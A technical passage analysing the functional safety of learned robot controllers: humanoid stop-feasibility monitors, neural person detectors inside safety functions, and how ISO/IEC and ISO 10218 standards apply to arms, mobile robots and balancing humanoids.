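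The scores also can't be treated as probabilities. Nearly all stops from a given state end the same way, so the true probabilities should be close to 0 or 1. But many of the scores must be close to 0.5, because moving the threshold from 0.47 to 0.57 changes the monitor from very conservative to rather permissive.

The claim about SIL 2 depends on which of two IEC 61508 scales applies. For a safety function needed no more than once a year, the standard rates the probability that it fails when needed, and SIL 2 allows between one failure in 1,000 and one in 100. A monitor that misses 0.62% of unsafe states fits this range. For functions needed more often, which normally include the stops on a machine, the standard rates the frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFHD), and the SIL 2 limit is 10⁻⁶ per hour.

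Suppose the robot enters an unstoppable state once an hour. The monitor would miss

0.0062 × 1 = 0.0062 states per hour

which is 6,200 times the SIL 2 limit. Not every miss would hurt someone, because a stop also has to be necessary at that moment. But even if this were true of only one miss in a hundred, the rate would still be 62 times too high. To meet the limit without that allowance, the robot could enter an unstoppable state only once in 6,200 hours, or about eight and a half months of continuous operation. In the conveyor task it did so on every run.

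The 99.38% figure also comes from simulation, at a setting that raises a false alarm in 38% of safe states. On the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unsafe states. Neighbouring states are so alike that the monitor may miss a whole dangerous episode, so these percentages don't measure the share of dangerous episodes it catches.

A SIL also covers hardware faults and the development process, but the team's percentage includes neither. If a joint sensor freezes, for example, the walking policy and the monitor may receive the same wrong angle, so both could fail at the same time.

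Three of the PRISM researchers also worked on the later, more cautious Siemens study of a G1 cell. In that study, Ding and colleagues describe the monitor's output as a probabilistic confidence, not a certifiable guarantee. They expect the monitor to reduce the remaining risk, but say it does not by itself support a claim about PFHD or diagnostic coverage.

### Safe-Stop chooses between standing and falling

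PRISM predicts whether a stop will work but has no fallback when it won't. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, September 2026) proposes Safe-Stop, which adds one. When a stop command arrives, two networks estimate whether a learned stop policy can still bring the robot to a safe standstill. If both predict that it can, the stop policy takes over. Otherwise, the robot damps its joints and goes to the ground.

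One of the two networks learns from the outcomes of stops, as PRISM's monitor does. The other learns a *reach-avoid* value, which measures whether the robot can reach a goal (standing still) while avoiding failure (falling). It calculates each state's value from that of the next state. Neither network depends on what the robot was doing before, so a builder can use both with a new task policy without retraining them.

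Requiring both networks to approve a state makes the system more cautious. Suppose each network wrongly approves 10% of unstoppable states. If their errors are independent, both approve only 1% of unstoppable states, but if their errors are identical, both still approve 10%. Two networks trained for the same robot and stop policy probably make some of the same errors, just as two contactors in an overheated cabinet can fail from the same cause.

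The rule also rejects more states from which the robot could have stopped. If each network recognises 90% of such states and the errors are independent, both recognise only 81%. In the other 19%, the robot collapses although it could have stayed up.

A false alarm is therefore much more serious in Safe-Stop than in PRISM. When PRISM misclassifies a stoppable state as unsafe and triggers the fallback controller, the robot very probably stops safely and the only harm is to production. The same mistake in Safe-Stop makes a humanoid fall, possibly next to the person who pressed the button.

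How the robot falls then matters too. Long and colleagues use damping as their example, but a builder could instead use a policy trained to land well, such as the one Meng and colleagues developed, and keep people out of the area where the robot might land.

### Looking further ahead with λ-reachability

Learning by working backwards one moment at a time can be slow. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, June 2026) presents a faster method, tested on G1 robots.

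Their method starts from a safety signal ℓ, which is negative while the robot is safe and positive when it is not. One part of the signal for balance depends on the robot's tilt:

ℓ = (tilt − 45°) ÷ 45°

At a tilt of 9 degrees, ℓ is −0.8. When the robot is lying flat at 90 degrees, ℓ is 1. The value V of a state is the worst signal that will occur from then on:

V(now) = max(ℓ now, ℓ one step later, ℓ two steps later, …)

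A robot that leans only 9 degrees but is about to fall flat therefore has a V of 1. The network has to predict V before the fall.

In the older one-step method, the network learns V from the current signal and its own estimate of V at the next step. Each update carries information about a fall back by only one step. At 50 steps a second, it takes 50 updates for a fall to affect the estimate for one second earlier, and errors can build up over those updates.

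λ-reachability looks n steps ahead instead:

target = max(ℓ now, …, ℓ at step n − 1, V at step n)

The method picks n, the number of steps it looks ahead, at random, with an average of 1 ÷ (1 − λ). That average is 100 steps, or two seconds, when λ is 0.99, and two steps when λ is 0.5. The method includes the last term, the network's own estimate, with probability 0.99ⁿ, or about 37% for 100 steps. Chen and colleagues prove that an exact version of this procedure converges to a single answer, and that the answer approaches the true V as λ approaches 1.

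The networks were tested on a robot that people pushed and on one that had balls thrown at it. The table shows the share of unsafe states that each network classified as safe.

| Method | Pushes, simulated | Pushes, real | Balls, simulated | Balls, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 0.21% | 20.31% | 6.12% | 30.54% |
| λ = 0.5 | 31.91% | 18.77% | 48.02% | 48.35% |
| Older one-step method | 49.31% | 45.21% | 60.47% | 72.20% |
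| Trained directly on outcomes | 0.09% | 19.92% | 2.05% | 23.21% |

The long look ahead clearly helps, but errors were far more frequent on the real robot than in simulation. For pushes, the share of missed unsafe states rose almost a hundredfold. Better learning would not have prevented this, because a network trained directly on the outcomes of simulated runs also missed about 20% of unsafe states. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy sensor readings caused the increase. A network that looks far ahead relies on the future being predictable, which may explain why the shorter look ahead did slightly better for real pushes. The long look ahead kept its advantage for the balls, which a motion-capture system tracked and whose flight is easy to predict.

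The simulated and real tests also used different versions of the robot and its policy, so the gap between simulation and reality may not account for all of the change. Still, the monitor's 0.21% in simulation was a very poor guide to its performance on the real robot.

V describes the policy currently running, so a positive V means that this policy will fail, though a fallback controller might still save the robot. To estimate stoppability with this method, a builder would have to train the network on runs of the fallback controller.

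### What happens when a monitor takes over

A monitor prevents a fall only if it reacts in time and its fallback controller is good enough. Feng, Singh and colleagues tested both together in October 2026 in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*. Their monitor predicts whether a balancing controller can bring a G1 humanoid back to a steady stance within three seconds, and hands over to that controller if it predicts that recovery will fail.

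It also hands over when its prediction is uncertain. A second network learns to imitate the first on familiar states, so a large difference between their outputs indicates an unfamiliar state, which the monitor treats as unrecoverable. To make such states rarer, Feng and colleagues trained an "explorer" that pushes the simulated robot and shifts its hips to reach states missing from the data. Over 30 rounds, the share of recoverable states that the monitor recognised after hard pushes rose from 67% to 89%.

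They then ran 4,096 simulated walks for each setting, with a normal walking policy and with one that received noisy and interrupted sensor data.

| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Walks in which the monitor took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal | 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
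| Degraded | 0.3 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The monitor helped the degraded policy most, cutting its falls by more than half. This makes it attractive to a builder who retrains often and can't be sure how good the next version will be. But it interrupted almost every walk, so the robot would do little useful work.

With the normal policy, the monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking and predicted every fall in advance, but it prevented only about a quarter of the falls under the hardest pushes. In the rest, the balancing controller could not keep the robot upright. Under those pushes, the torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction of failure. That may be enough time to start a protective fall, but a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover only 93 centimetres, which is not enough to get clear of a robot 1.3 metres tall.

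Feng and colleagues describe their monitor's outputs as uncalibrated, so a predicted risk of 10% need not correspond to one failure in ten. They demonstrated the monitor on a real G1 but did not measure how often the robot fell.

An earlier experiment shows how much such a monitor depends on the disturbances in its training data. In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) predicted when a standing Digit robot would fall after a push from behind. In simulation, their system warned of falls 1.17 seconds ahead on average, and switching to the manufacturer's controller prevented 97% of them. When the pushes came from the side, which were not in the training data, false alarms rose from none to 13%. In the wider tests, the predicted time to a fall was wrong by as much as 2.4 seconds. Extra training with side pushes removed most of these errors, but only because the researchers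 knew which pushes were missing.

In the tests on the real Digit, the recovery controller took over at every alarm, so nobody could tell whether the robot would have fallen without it. False alarms are harder to measure on a working robot when the monitor intervenes more reliably.

### What a certifier could accept

None of these monitors has the PFHD, self-checking or guaranteed reaction time that a certifier would ask for. For example, Prabhakaran and colleagues report an average computing time of 6 milliseconds on the real robot, but an average doesn't guarantee a maximum. In simulation, communication delays sometimes slowed their system to fewer than its planned 40 checks a second.

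The developers could not fill the gap with simulation either. For a robot that stops once an hour, the PL d limit requires three million successful stops. A computer could simulate that many, but the result would hold only for the simulated floor, sensors and disturbances, and the friction test and the real pushes both show how much those assumptions matter.

An unrated monitor may still be acceptable if it can only request a stop and never prevent one. The light curtain, the safety PLC and the required distance would stay the same, and the monitor would reduce how often the robot was in a bad position when a stop command arrived. The engineer could not use the monitor to justify a shorter distance.

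Safe-Stop does not fit this arrangement as easily, because its networks decide whether the robot stays standing or falls after a person tells it to stop. A wrong decision either way can hurt someone, so the decision is part of the safety function. If a fence kept people outside the robot's fall zone, a wrong decision would damage only the robot.

Engineers can also use the predictions before the robot starts work, when nobody's safety depends on them. If simulated stops fail mostly above a certain walking speed, engineers can limit the speed. If the stops fail because an arm hits the conveyor, they can move the conveyor or change the fallback controller, then test the change on the real robot.

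## Machine learning inside the safety function

A stop monitor does not need a safety rating because a light curtain or scanner still protects people when the monitor is wrong. Some robot makers want to use a neural network to detect whether a person is present, which makes the network part of the safety function.

### Why makers want a network to detect people

A light curtain reacts the same way to a worker and a pallet, so an arm supplied by automated vehicles has to stop or slow down for every delivery. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype from two German research institutes that uses cameras and a neural network to distinguish people from vehicles. Vehicles don't affect the arm's speed. It runs at full speed while people stay in the outermost of three zones, slows down when someone enters the middle one, and stops when someone enters the innermost.

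A mobile robot's danger zone moves with it, so a fixed light curtain cannot enclose it. The robot has to carry its own sensors past shelves, boxes and door frames all day. NVIDIA gives the example of autonomous forklifts loading trailers. Their sensors treat the cargo and the trailer walls as obstacles, so the forklifts slow to a crawl or stop.

### What certified sensors detect

Most mobile robots use laser scanners, which measure the distance to whatever reflects the beam. A typical scanner covers a single horizontal plane. If the plane is 20 centimetres above the floor, the scanner detects a standing worker's shins but not the head of someone leaning down from a platform.

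A newer sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair uses ultrasound to cover a field of 180 by 180 degrees, according to Wiley Industry News' *Adar One 3D Ultrasonic Sensor Expands Safety Concepts in Robotics* (2026). exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) rates it at SIL 2 and PL d. The certificate lists 2,951 dangerous failures per billion hours, of which the sensor detects 2,801 by itself:

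diagnostic coverage = 2,801 ÷ 2,951 ≈ 95%

The other 150 give a PFHD of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 15% of what PL d allows for the whole safety function.

The sensor is certified to detect "persons, body parts or hazardous objects" above a certain size. It doesn't have to identify what it detects, so a tester can check it with objects of known size, but it also cannot distinguish a worker from a pallet.

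A network that makes this distinction relies on appearance, so its output can depend on clothing, posture, lighting and training data. Like a learned policy's mistakes, its mistakes have no PFHD.

### How ISO/IEC classifies AI in safety systems

The 2024 technical report from ISO/IEC, numbered TR 5469, covers three uses of AI:

- AI that performs part of a safety function
- conventional safety functions that protect people from a machine controlled by AI
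- AI that helps engineers to design safety functions

The report offers non-binding guidance. It notes that established functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it.

ISO/IEC sorts each application by usage level, which describes where the AI is and what it can affect. The table gives some examples.

| Level | Position of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make automated decisions | A network that triggers a protective stop |
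| A2 | In the safety system, unable to make such decisions | A network that only diagnoses camera faults |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates stop logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that generates a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A policy that causes frequent protective stops |
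| D | Outside the safety function and segregated from it | A policy that cannot affect the safety system |

A separate scale sorts the technology into three classes by how well engineers can assess it. Existing standards are enough to assess Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. Parts of one system can fall into different classes. The software libraries that run a network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

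At Level D, existing standards are enough for a network of any class, even Class III. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may continue learning during operation. This is a strong reason to keep a learned policy out of the safety function.

### Where three learned components belong

The arm policy in the tray cell belongs at Level D, or at Level C if it causes frequent stops.

A person detector belongs at Level A1 if its output can stop the robot or allow it to keep moving. ISO/IEC analyzes a similar case, in which a mobile transport robot uses cameras. A network estimates the distance to every point in the image, and conventional software checks whether anything is inside the protected space. ISO/IEC places the network at Level A1 and in Class II.

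That network only has to measure distance. A network that distinguishes workers from pallets is harder to specify, because someone has to define what a person may look like. ISO/IEC raises this difficulty for pedestrian detection in cars, but still assigns the network to Class II. In both examples, ISO/IEC bases the class on the methods available for checking the network and does not report that a real network passed the checks.

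A learned balance controller also seems to belong at Level A1 if a humanoid relies on it to stop safely. Segregating the controller cannot move it to Level D, because the robot would still need it to stop safely. Class II would require a method for showing that falls are rare enough. The studies of stop monitors do not provide one, so Class III is the more cautious choice for now.

The boundary between Levels C and D can be unclear. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a warning system for ships that refuel with hydrogen, in which learned models forecast how a leak will spread so that operators can act early. The paper places the models at Level D because a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of the forecast. But the forecast is meant to make shutdowns less frequent, which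 is the kind of indirect effect that defines Level C. At Level C, the builder also has to consider the technology class.

### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO/IEC is preparing a technical specification, TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), to follow the report. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. Voting and comments on the draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft, a stage at which national standards bodies can ask for substantial changes.

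According to *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of Part 1 by the German standards body DIN, the requirements will cover the AI's properties and risk factors, as well as development methods and system architectures. They will apply alongside existing functional safety standards, so a person detector will still need suitable hardware and a controlled development process.

The transport robot in the 2024 report illustrates the evidence a developer might have to provide. The developer defines a correct output and the range of inputs to test. Before testing, the developer also decides how much data to use and when to stop. Independent reviewers check the results, which cover errors in single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the complete data set.

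The report does not state how good these results must be for a given SIL, as the certification company Nemko Digital also points out. DIN's summary of the new requirements gives no such figures either.

Experts from the AI and functional safety committees are writing the specification together, according to BSI. NVIDIA reports that it has a convenor's role, and Agility Robotics contributes to the work. Both companies have practical experience with these systems, but also a commercial interest in requirements that their products can meet.

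### Why repeated misses are not independent

A person detector usually has several chances to detect someone. In the earlier example, a Digit humanoid had to detect a walking person at least 3.2 metres away to get down to the floor in time. If the person comes into clear view at 4.8 metres, the network has one second to detect them before they reach that distance, or ten chances at ten images per second.

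If it misses a person in 1% of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

This number is far too optimistic because the person wears the same clothes in the same light in all ten images. If a grey coat blends into a grey wall, it will probably still do so a tenth of a second later.

Let p be the chance of missing the person in the first image, and c the chance that each miss is followed by another. The chance of missing the person in all n images is then

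p × cⁿ⁻¹

The table shows the result for ten images when p is 1%.

| Chance that a miss is followed by another | Approaches missed completely |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent misses) | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 50% | 1 in 51,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 260 |
| 99% | 1 in 110 |

A faster camera hardly helps, because images taken closer together in time are more alike. If c is 90% for images a tenth of a second apart, it is about 95% at 20 images per second, and the network still misses about one approach in 270.

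Even this calculation may be too optimistic, because it keeps c constant. After nine misses, it is more likely that the network cannot recognise this person at all.

If ten people an hour approach the robot and c is 90%, the network misses about 0.039 approaches per hour. That rate is 39,000 times the PL d limit, or 39 times if only one miss in a thousand leads to an injury.

Correlation also affects how much testing is needed. With ten approaches an hour and no allowance for harmless misses, the network may miss at most one approach in ten million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million varied approaches without a miss. Counting images instead of approaches would overstate the evidence. A single camera can record 30 million images in 35 days, but the 864,000 images in a whole day's video of one worker may show only one set of clothes.

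ISO/IEC recommends basing the size of the test set on the target failure rate and the required confidence. For this hazard, each test should be a complete approach, and the tests should vary enough in people, clothing, posture and lighting.

### A small safety processor beside the network

The network needs a fast processor that is difficult to certify, so designers put a small safety processor beside it. NVIDIA's IGX Thor, a computer for industrial robots, has such a processor with its own power, clock and connections. NVIDIA calls it "SIL 3 capable", which means it could form part of a SIL 3 function. A person detector does not reach SIL 3 just because it runs on the same computer.

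NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint, an open-source design that uses fixed cameras around a workplace, shows how the parts work together:

1. A network detects and tracks people and vehicles, and reports events such as a person entering an area.
2. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data.
3. Another program combines events from several cameras. It discards late events and passes on only those with high confidence.
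4. A simple program on the safety processor decides whether to stop the robot, change its speed or mute its onboard protection.

The safety processor can respond to late results, hardware faults and warnings from the monitor. It cannot check whether the network is right that an area is empty, because it does not analyse the images. ISO/IEC reports that random memory errors rarely change a deep network's output. The faults that hardware checks catch are therefore probably a smaller part of the risk than mistakes in the trained network.

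The monitor is useful when a lamp fails or steam covers a camera. It may not react to a sharp, well-lit image of a worker crouching behind a box, even if the network misses the worker. ISO/IEC warns that networks can be wrong and still report high confidence.

A high confidence threshold in step 3 prevents false stops but may discard a weak detection of someone half hidden by a shelf. NVIDIA lets builders change this logic. It would be safer to require high confidence before muting a protection, but only low confidence before stopping the robot.

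### Two different detectors

A builder can also use two detectors and stop the robot if either detects a person. As with a pair of contactors, shared causes of failure limit the benefit. If each detector misses one approach in 1,000 and 5% of the misses have a shared cause, such as poor light, both miss about one approach in 20,000, rather than the one in a million expected if their misses were independent.

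ISO/IEC therefore recommends that redundant networks differ from each other. Separate teams can train them using different data, labelling rules and types of sensor.

Fraunhofer IKS combines its network with conventional motion detection, which can detect people who are partly hidden or wearing unfamiliar protective clothing. Motion detection may miss someone who stands still, but the network has a different weakness. Motion detection on its own also reacts to vehicles, so the builder has to decide when the network may override it, and each exception makes safety depend more on the network.

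### Using detection to relax a cautious default

In a third design, the robot follows cautious conventional limits unless the network detects nobody nearby. In NVIDIA's trailer-loading example, the safety processor mutes the forklift's onboard protection when the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area. The protection returns when a worker enters the area or the monitor detects a camera problem.

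This default protects people if the system recognises that the camera network has failed, but not if the network misses a worker, because the onboard protection then stays muted. The network is therefore part of the safety function, even though it only removes restrictions.

The same problem affects an arm that moves at 0.25 metres per second by default and at 1 metre per second when the network detects nobody. In the earlier example, stopping from these speeds required separations of 0.31 and 0.89 metres, before allowances. If a conventional scanner stops the arm only when someone comes within 0.31 metres, and the network misses a person while the arm is at full speed, the arm and the person collide with the arm still moving at about 0.9 metres per second.

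The builder can prevent this by setting the scanner's distance to 0.89 metres. The scanner then protects people at either speed, and the network only slows the arm earlier to avoid unnecessary stops. This gives up some of the space the network was supposed to save, but it does not depend on an unproven detector.

### NVIDIA's computer and Agility's person detector

NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a safety system that combines IGX Thor with an operating system and safety applications, on 22 June 2026. Agility Robotics is using IGX Thor for onboard person detection in its fifth-generation Digit.

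The companies' June publications mention several assessments, but these cover different things:

| Item | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Thor chip and Halos Core, the base operating system | TÜV SÜD had inspected them against ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars |
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and the link to the sensors | TÜV Rheinland was inspecting whether they were ready for certification |
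| Trailer-loading example | TÜV Rheinland had inspected the safety concept |
| Digit's detection of people | Agility planned an inspection at NVIDIA's laboratory, followed by third-party certification |

A robot maker does not have to repeat the assessments of the chip and operating system, which provide evidence about hardware faults, software development and the separation between programs. They do not show how often a neural network running on the computer fails to detect a person, and neither company's June publication gives that rate.

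NVIDIA's laboratory is accredited to inspect AI and functional safety. It checks whether a customer has integrated NVIDIA's components correctly and met the safety requirements, then issues an inspection certificate. An outside body such as TÜV Rheinland still has to certify the finished system. New EU rules will also require outside assessment of some learned safety functions.

According to OODA Loop's November 2025 report *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*, Agility was aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027 of robots that work close to people. For AI in safety functions, the company wants developers to measure how well a network performs and what causes its failures, then keep monitoring it after deployment.

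Monitoring is difficult because a detector that misses a person does not record the miss. A conventional sensor on the same robot could help. If an ultrasonic sensor detects something where the network reports empty space, the robot can save the images for a person to check. This would reveal some of the network's misses, but not those in places that neither sensor covers.

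## Which safety standards apply to which robot

Agility plans to have Digit's person detection certified. But a certificate always refers to a particular standard, and no published ISO standard has requirements for keeping a walking robot upright. Existing standards cover fixed arms much better.

### Three tiers of standards

Machinery safety standards form three tiers:

- **Type A** standards give general principles. ISO 12100 explains how to find a machine's hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them.
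- **Type B** standards give methods that work on many machines. ISO 13849-1 rates safety functions, and ISO 13855 sets the distance to a light curtain.
- **Type C** standards give the rules for one kind of machine. ISO 10218 does this for industrial robots.

If two standards conflict, the type C standard takes precedence. In the tray cell, for example, the general method in ISO 13849-1 gave PL e for the function that stops the arm when a worker reaches in. The robot standard's default for this function is PL d, so the engineer may design to PL d.

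If no type C standard covers a machine, its builder has to work from the type A and type B standards. This is legitimate, but it leaves many more decisions to the builder's judgement.

### What a certificate covers

ISO writes standards but does not certify products. A manufacturer can declare that a product meets a standard, or pay a testing body such as TÜV SÜD or exida to check it and issue a certificate. An outside check is compulsory only where the law requires it.

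| Item | Who checks it | What the result covers | Effect of retraining the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component, such as a safety PLC | Usually an outside testing body | The component, under stated conditions | None, if the policy is outside the component |
| Robot arm | Its manufacturer, sometimes with a testing body | The arm and its built-in safety functions | None, if those functions and their settings stay the same |
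| Installed cell | The integrator, the company that builds the cell | Arm, gripper, workpieces, program and safeguards together | The integrator should review the risk assessment |

ISO 10218-1 treats an arm as "partly completed machinery" because it becomes a working machine only when an integrator fits a gripper and sets the arm up for a specific task. A cell built from certified parts can therefore still be unsafe. For example, a light curtain with a PL e certificate gives little protection if it stands too close to the arm.

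Hartmann and colleagues compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of the robot standard and list no rule about retraining a neural network, so an engineer has to reason from the existing rules. Retraining the arm's policy leaves the safety settings and their checksum unchanged. But the 2025 edition counts the task program as part of the robot application, and a learned policy does the job of a task program. The retrained policy may cause more stops or turn the sharp edge of a part towards the worker. Reviewing the change can be quick if the engineer originally assumed the worst movement that the safety limits allow.

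Retraining a person detector is more serious because the network is part of the safety function. The assessor's test results for the old weights are not evidence for the new ones.

### What the 2025 robot standard requires

ISO 10218 has one part for robot manufacturers and another for integrators. The manufacturers' part now divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a manipulator mass of at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at 250 millimetres per second at most. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II.

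Class I safety functions generally need only PL b, so they are allowed to fail dangerously up to ten times as often as the PL d functions of a Class II robot. Few production arms will qualify as Class I, because at the class's speed limit of 250 millimetres per second, a gripper takes 3.2 seconds to travel 80 centimetres.

The 2011 edition generally required PL d for every safety function, but the new edition sets a default for each function. The table gives four robot-cell examples from IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

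| Safety function | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous machine functions stop | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that the safeguard controls stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling switch | Protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | The robot stays at or below 250 millimetres per second | PL d or SIL 2 |

The lower level for the emergency stop fits its role as a backup that somebody has to press.

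It is unclear how binding these defaults are. Hartmann and colleagues call the annex that contains them normative, which means compulsory for anyone who claims to meet the standard. IBF Solutions, whose author sits on ISO's robotics committee, calls it informative and adds that a designer may depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment. An integrator should probably treat the defaults as binding unless such an assessment is on file.

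Several other new rules matter for an arm run by a learned policy:

- **Safety settings.** The robot must generate checksums or similar identifiers for its safety settings, and the integrator must protect the settings against unauthorised changes.
- **Communication.** Safety messages need protection against corruption, delay and "masking", in which a false message passes for a genuine one. The required measures depend on which of three categories the network belongs to.
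- **Cybersecurity.** The manufacturer must assess cyber threats. If a threat could make the robot dangerous, the manufacturer must add protection such as user authentication and encryption.
- **Stopping limits.** New safety functions can limit an arm's stopping time and stopping distance. For an arm without them, the manufacturer has to measure both at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, load and reach. For a learned policy, the engineer should use the 100% figures.
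- **Power failure.** The arm must stay in a safe position when its power fails. A standing humanoid could not meet this rule.

### Collaboration belongs to the application

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbs most of ISO/TS 15066 and drops the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is safe beside a worker while holding a foam block may be unsafe while holding a knife.

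The move put the formula for speed and separation monitoring in a normative annex. The force and pressure limits remain in an informative annex, although the main text refers to them. Integrators who rely on force limiting must now measure contact forces and pressures and specifically assess contact with the head and face. They must also tell the user the effective masses and contact areas they assumed.

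Hartmann and colleagues expect these measurements to lengthen commissioning and raise engineering costs. They suggest that simulation could reduce the number of physical tests by finding the critical points first. That would be especially useful with a learned policy.

### Nothing specific to learned control

Hartmann and colleagues compared both parts of the standard and report no requirement that mentions machine learning. A factory may apparently use a learned policy for an arm's ordinary movements, but the standard contains no test for such a policy.

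This is adequate for the tray cell, but not for an arm that pours acid. For that arm, the integrator has to cover task mistakes in the general risk assessment, without a method for estimating how often the network will make them.

A planned ISO standard, ISO 26264-1, will cover the quality, security and privacy of datasets used to train and test humanoid robots, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute. It was an early working draft in April 2026. Good data would make dangerous mistakes less likely, but meeting a dataset standard would not show how often a robot still makes them.

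### Mobile robots and the American standards

The United States adopts ISO 10218 as a national standard, according to The Robot Report. The US version is currently called ANSI/A3 R15.06, after its publisher, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3).

A3 has a separate series, R15.08, for industrial mobile robots. ANSI lists a part for manufacturers (2020), one for integrators and robot fleets (2023) and one for users (2026). The series is mainly for workplaces where people are trained to work with the robots. A3 reaffirmed the manufacturers' part in 2026 without technical changes, so its requirements still date from 2020.

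The first part of R15.08 is the only safety standard that does not exclude legged robots, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of an IEEE study group. The standard covers arms on mobile bases without specifying how the base moves. It also requires the robot to remain stable while travelling, but its tests cover only loads that are too heavy or too far from the base. They would not cover the fall of a humanoid that trips over a cable with empty hands.

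### Which standard covers which robot

ISO's standards do not fully cover balancing robots, according to a 2025 proposal for a new standard reproduced by MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not apply in industry.

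| Robot | Published standards | Main gap | In preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm in a factory | ISO 10218-1 and -2; R15.06 in the US | No test for learned control | – |
| Arm on a stable wheeled base in a factory | ISO 10218 for the arm; ISO 3691-4 if the base is a driverless truck; R15.08 in the US | No ISO standard for the whole robot | ISO 26058-1 |
| Legged humanoid in a factory | None from ISO; R15.08 in the US does not exclude it | Balance, falling and stopping | ISO 25785-1 |
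| Legged humanoid in a home | ISO 13482 (2014) | No rules for active balance | New edition of ISO 13482 |

ISO 26058-1 will cover industrial mobile robots other than trucks and balancing robots, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*. The standard is still a working draft.

The revision of ISO 13482 is much further along. Its final draft had reached the approval phase by June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. The draft extends the standard from personal care to commercial services, so it could apply to a humanoid in a hotel. The 2014 edition calls for minimising the risk of overturning and refers manufacturers to stability tests for wheelchairs. Prather and Keller note that this edition does not address robots that balance themselves or change their footing.

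The applicable standard depends on the workplace as well as the robot. A Unitree G1 that carries boxes in a closed warehouse would come under ISO 25785-1, but the same robot unloading a dishwasher in a home would not. A manufacturer that sells one robot for both jobs will need to satisfy two standards, which may require different reactions to the same fault.

### The coming standard for robots that balance

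According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, ISO 25785-1 will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have legs or wheels, and any number of arms. The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access.

The standard will not apply to a robot whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. Makers often collect training data by steering a humanoid remotely, so the standard might not cover a robot while it records demonstrations but might cover the same robot once a learned policy takes over. The standard also excludes the hazards of handling dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal, which remain even if the robot balances well.

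In June 2026, the humanoid standard was a committee draft under consultation (ISO stage 30.20). It must then pass two votes among ISO's national members, each with at least 75% approval (ISO, 2026). *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company in the working group, describes a three-year timetable that began in July 2025. That would put publication around the middle of 2028. A second part, on integrating these robots into workplaces, is to follow. Until it is published, a humanoid could meet its own standard with no standard for the installed cell around it.

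Little is public about how the standard will require a robot to stop, and ISO's summary gives no stopping method. Novanta reports that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. The standard might then require that a stop not endanger anyone nearby, and accept either a balanced standstill or a controlled descent to the floor. Assessors would need an agreed way to measure whether a robot achieves that outcome.

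### What the IEEE study group found

Prather and Keller's study group found no published test method designed for humanoids. It declined to define "humanoid" because any precise definition would exclude some robots that people call humanoids. Instead, it suggested classifying all robots by what they can do, how they behave and where they work.

One of its example scales ranks what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power.

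| Level | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | All power goes off at once |
| 1 | Brakes absorb the robot's energy |
| 2 | The robot curls up to endanger less space, whatever is around it |
| 3 | The robot observes its surroundings and moves to a safe state |
| 3-1 | As level 3, with enough reserve power to do so after the main supply fails |
| 4 | The robot always moves so that a failure or power loss will not endanger anyone |

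The scale gives buyers a vocabulary they currently lack. A robot that drops when someone presses the button is at level 0, while one that directs its fall away from people is closer to level 3. But the group would classify a robot by the highest level it can reach, which doesn't measure how reliably it gets there. A level 3 robot that fails to find a safe state in one stop out of ten could be more dangerous than a level 1 robot that behaves the same way every time.

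Another scale describes how far learning determines a robot's behaviour. Its upper levels include policies that keep learning during operation, so they would never have a fixed version to test.

The group concludes that performance levels and SILs are necessary but insufficient for stability, because whether a robot recovers its balance also depends on its posture, the floor and the push it receives. It recommends an approach for humanoids similar to ISO 21448, the car industry's separate standard for hazards that arise without a fault.

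It proposes several example tests, including:

- standing on flat and sloping surfaces while someone pushes or pulls the robot
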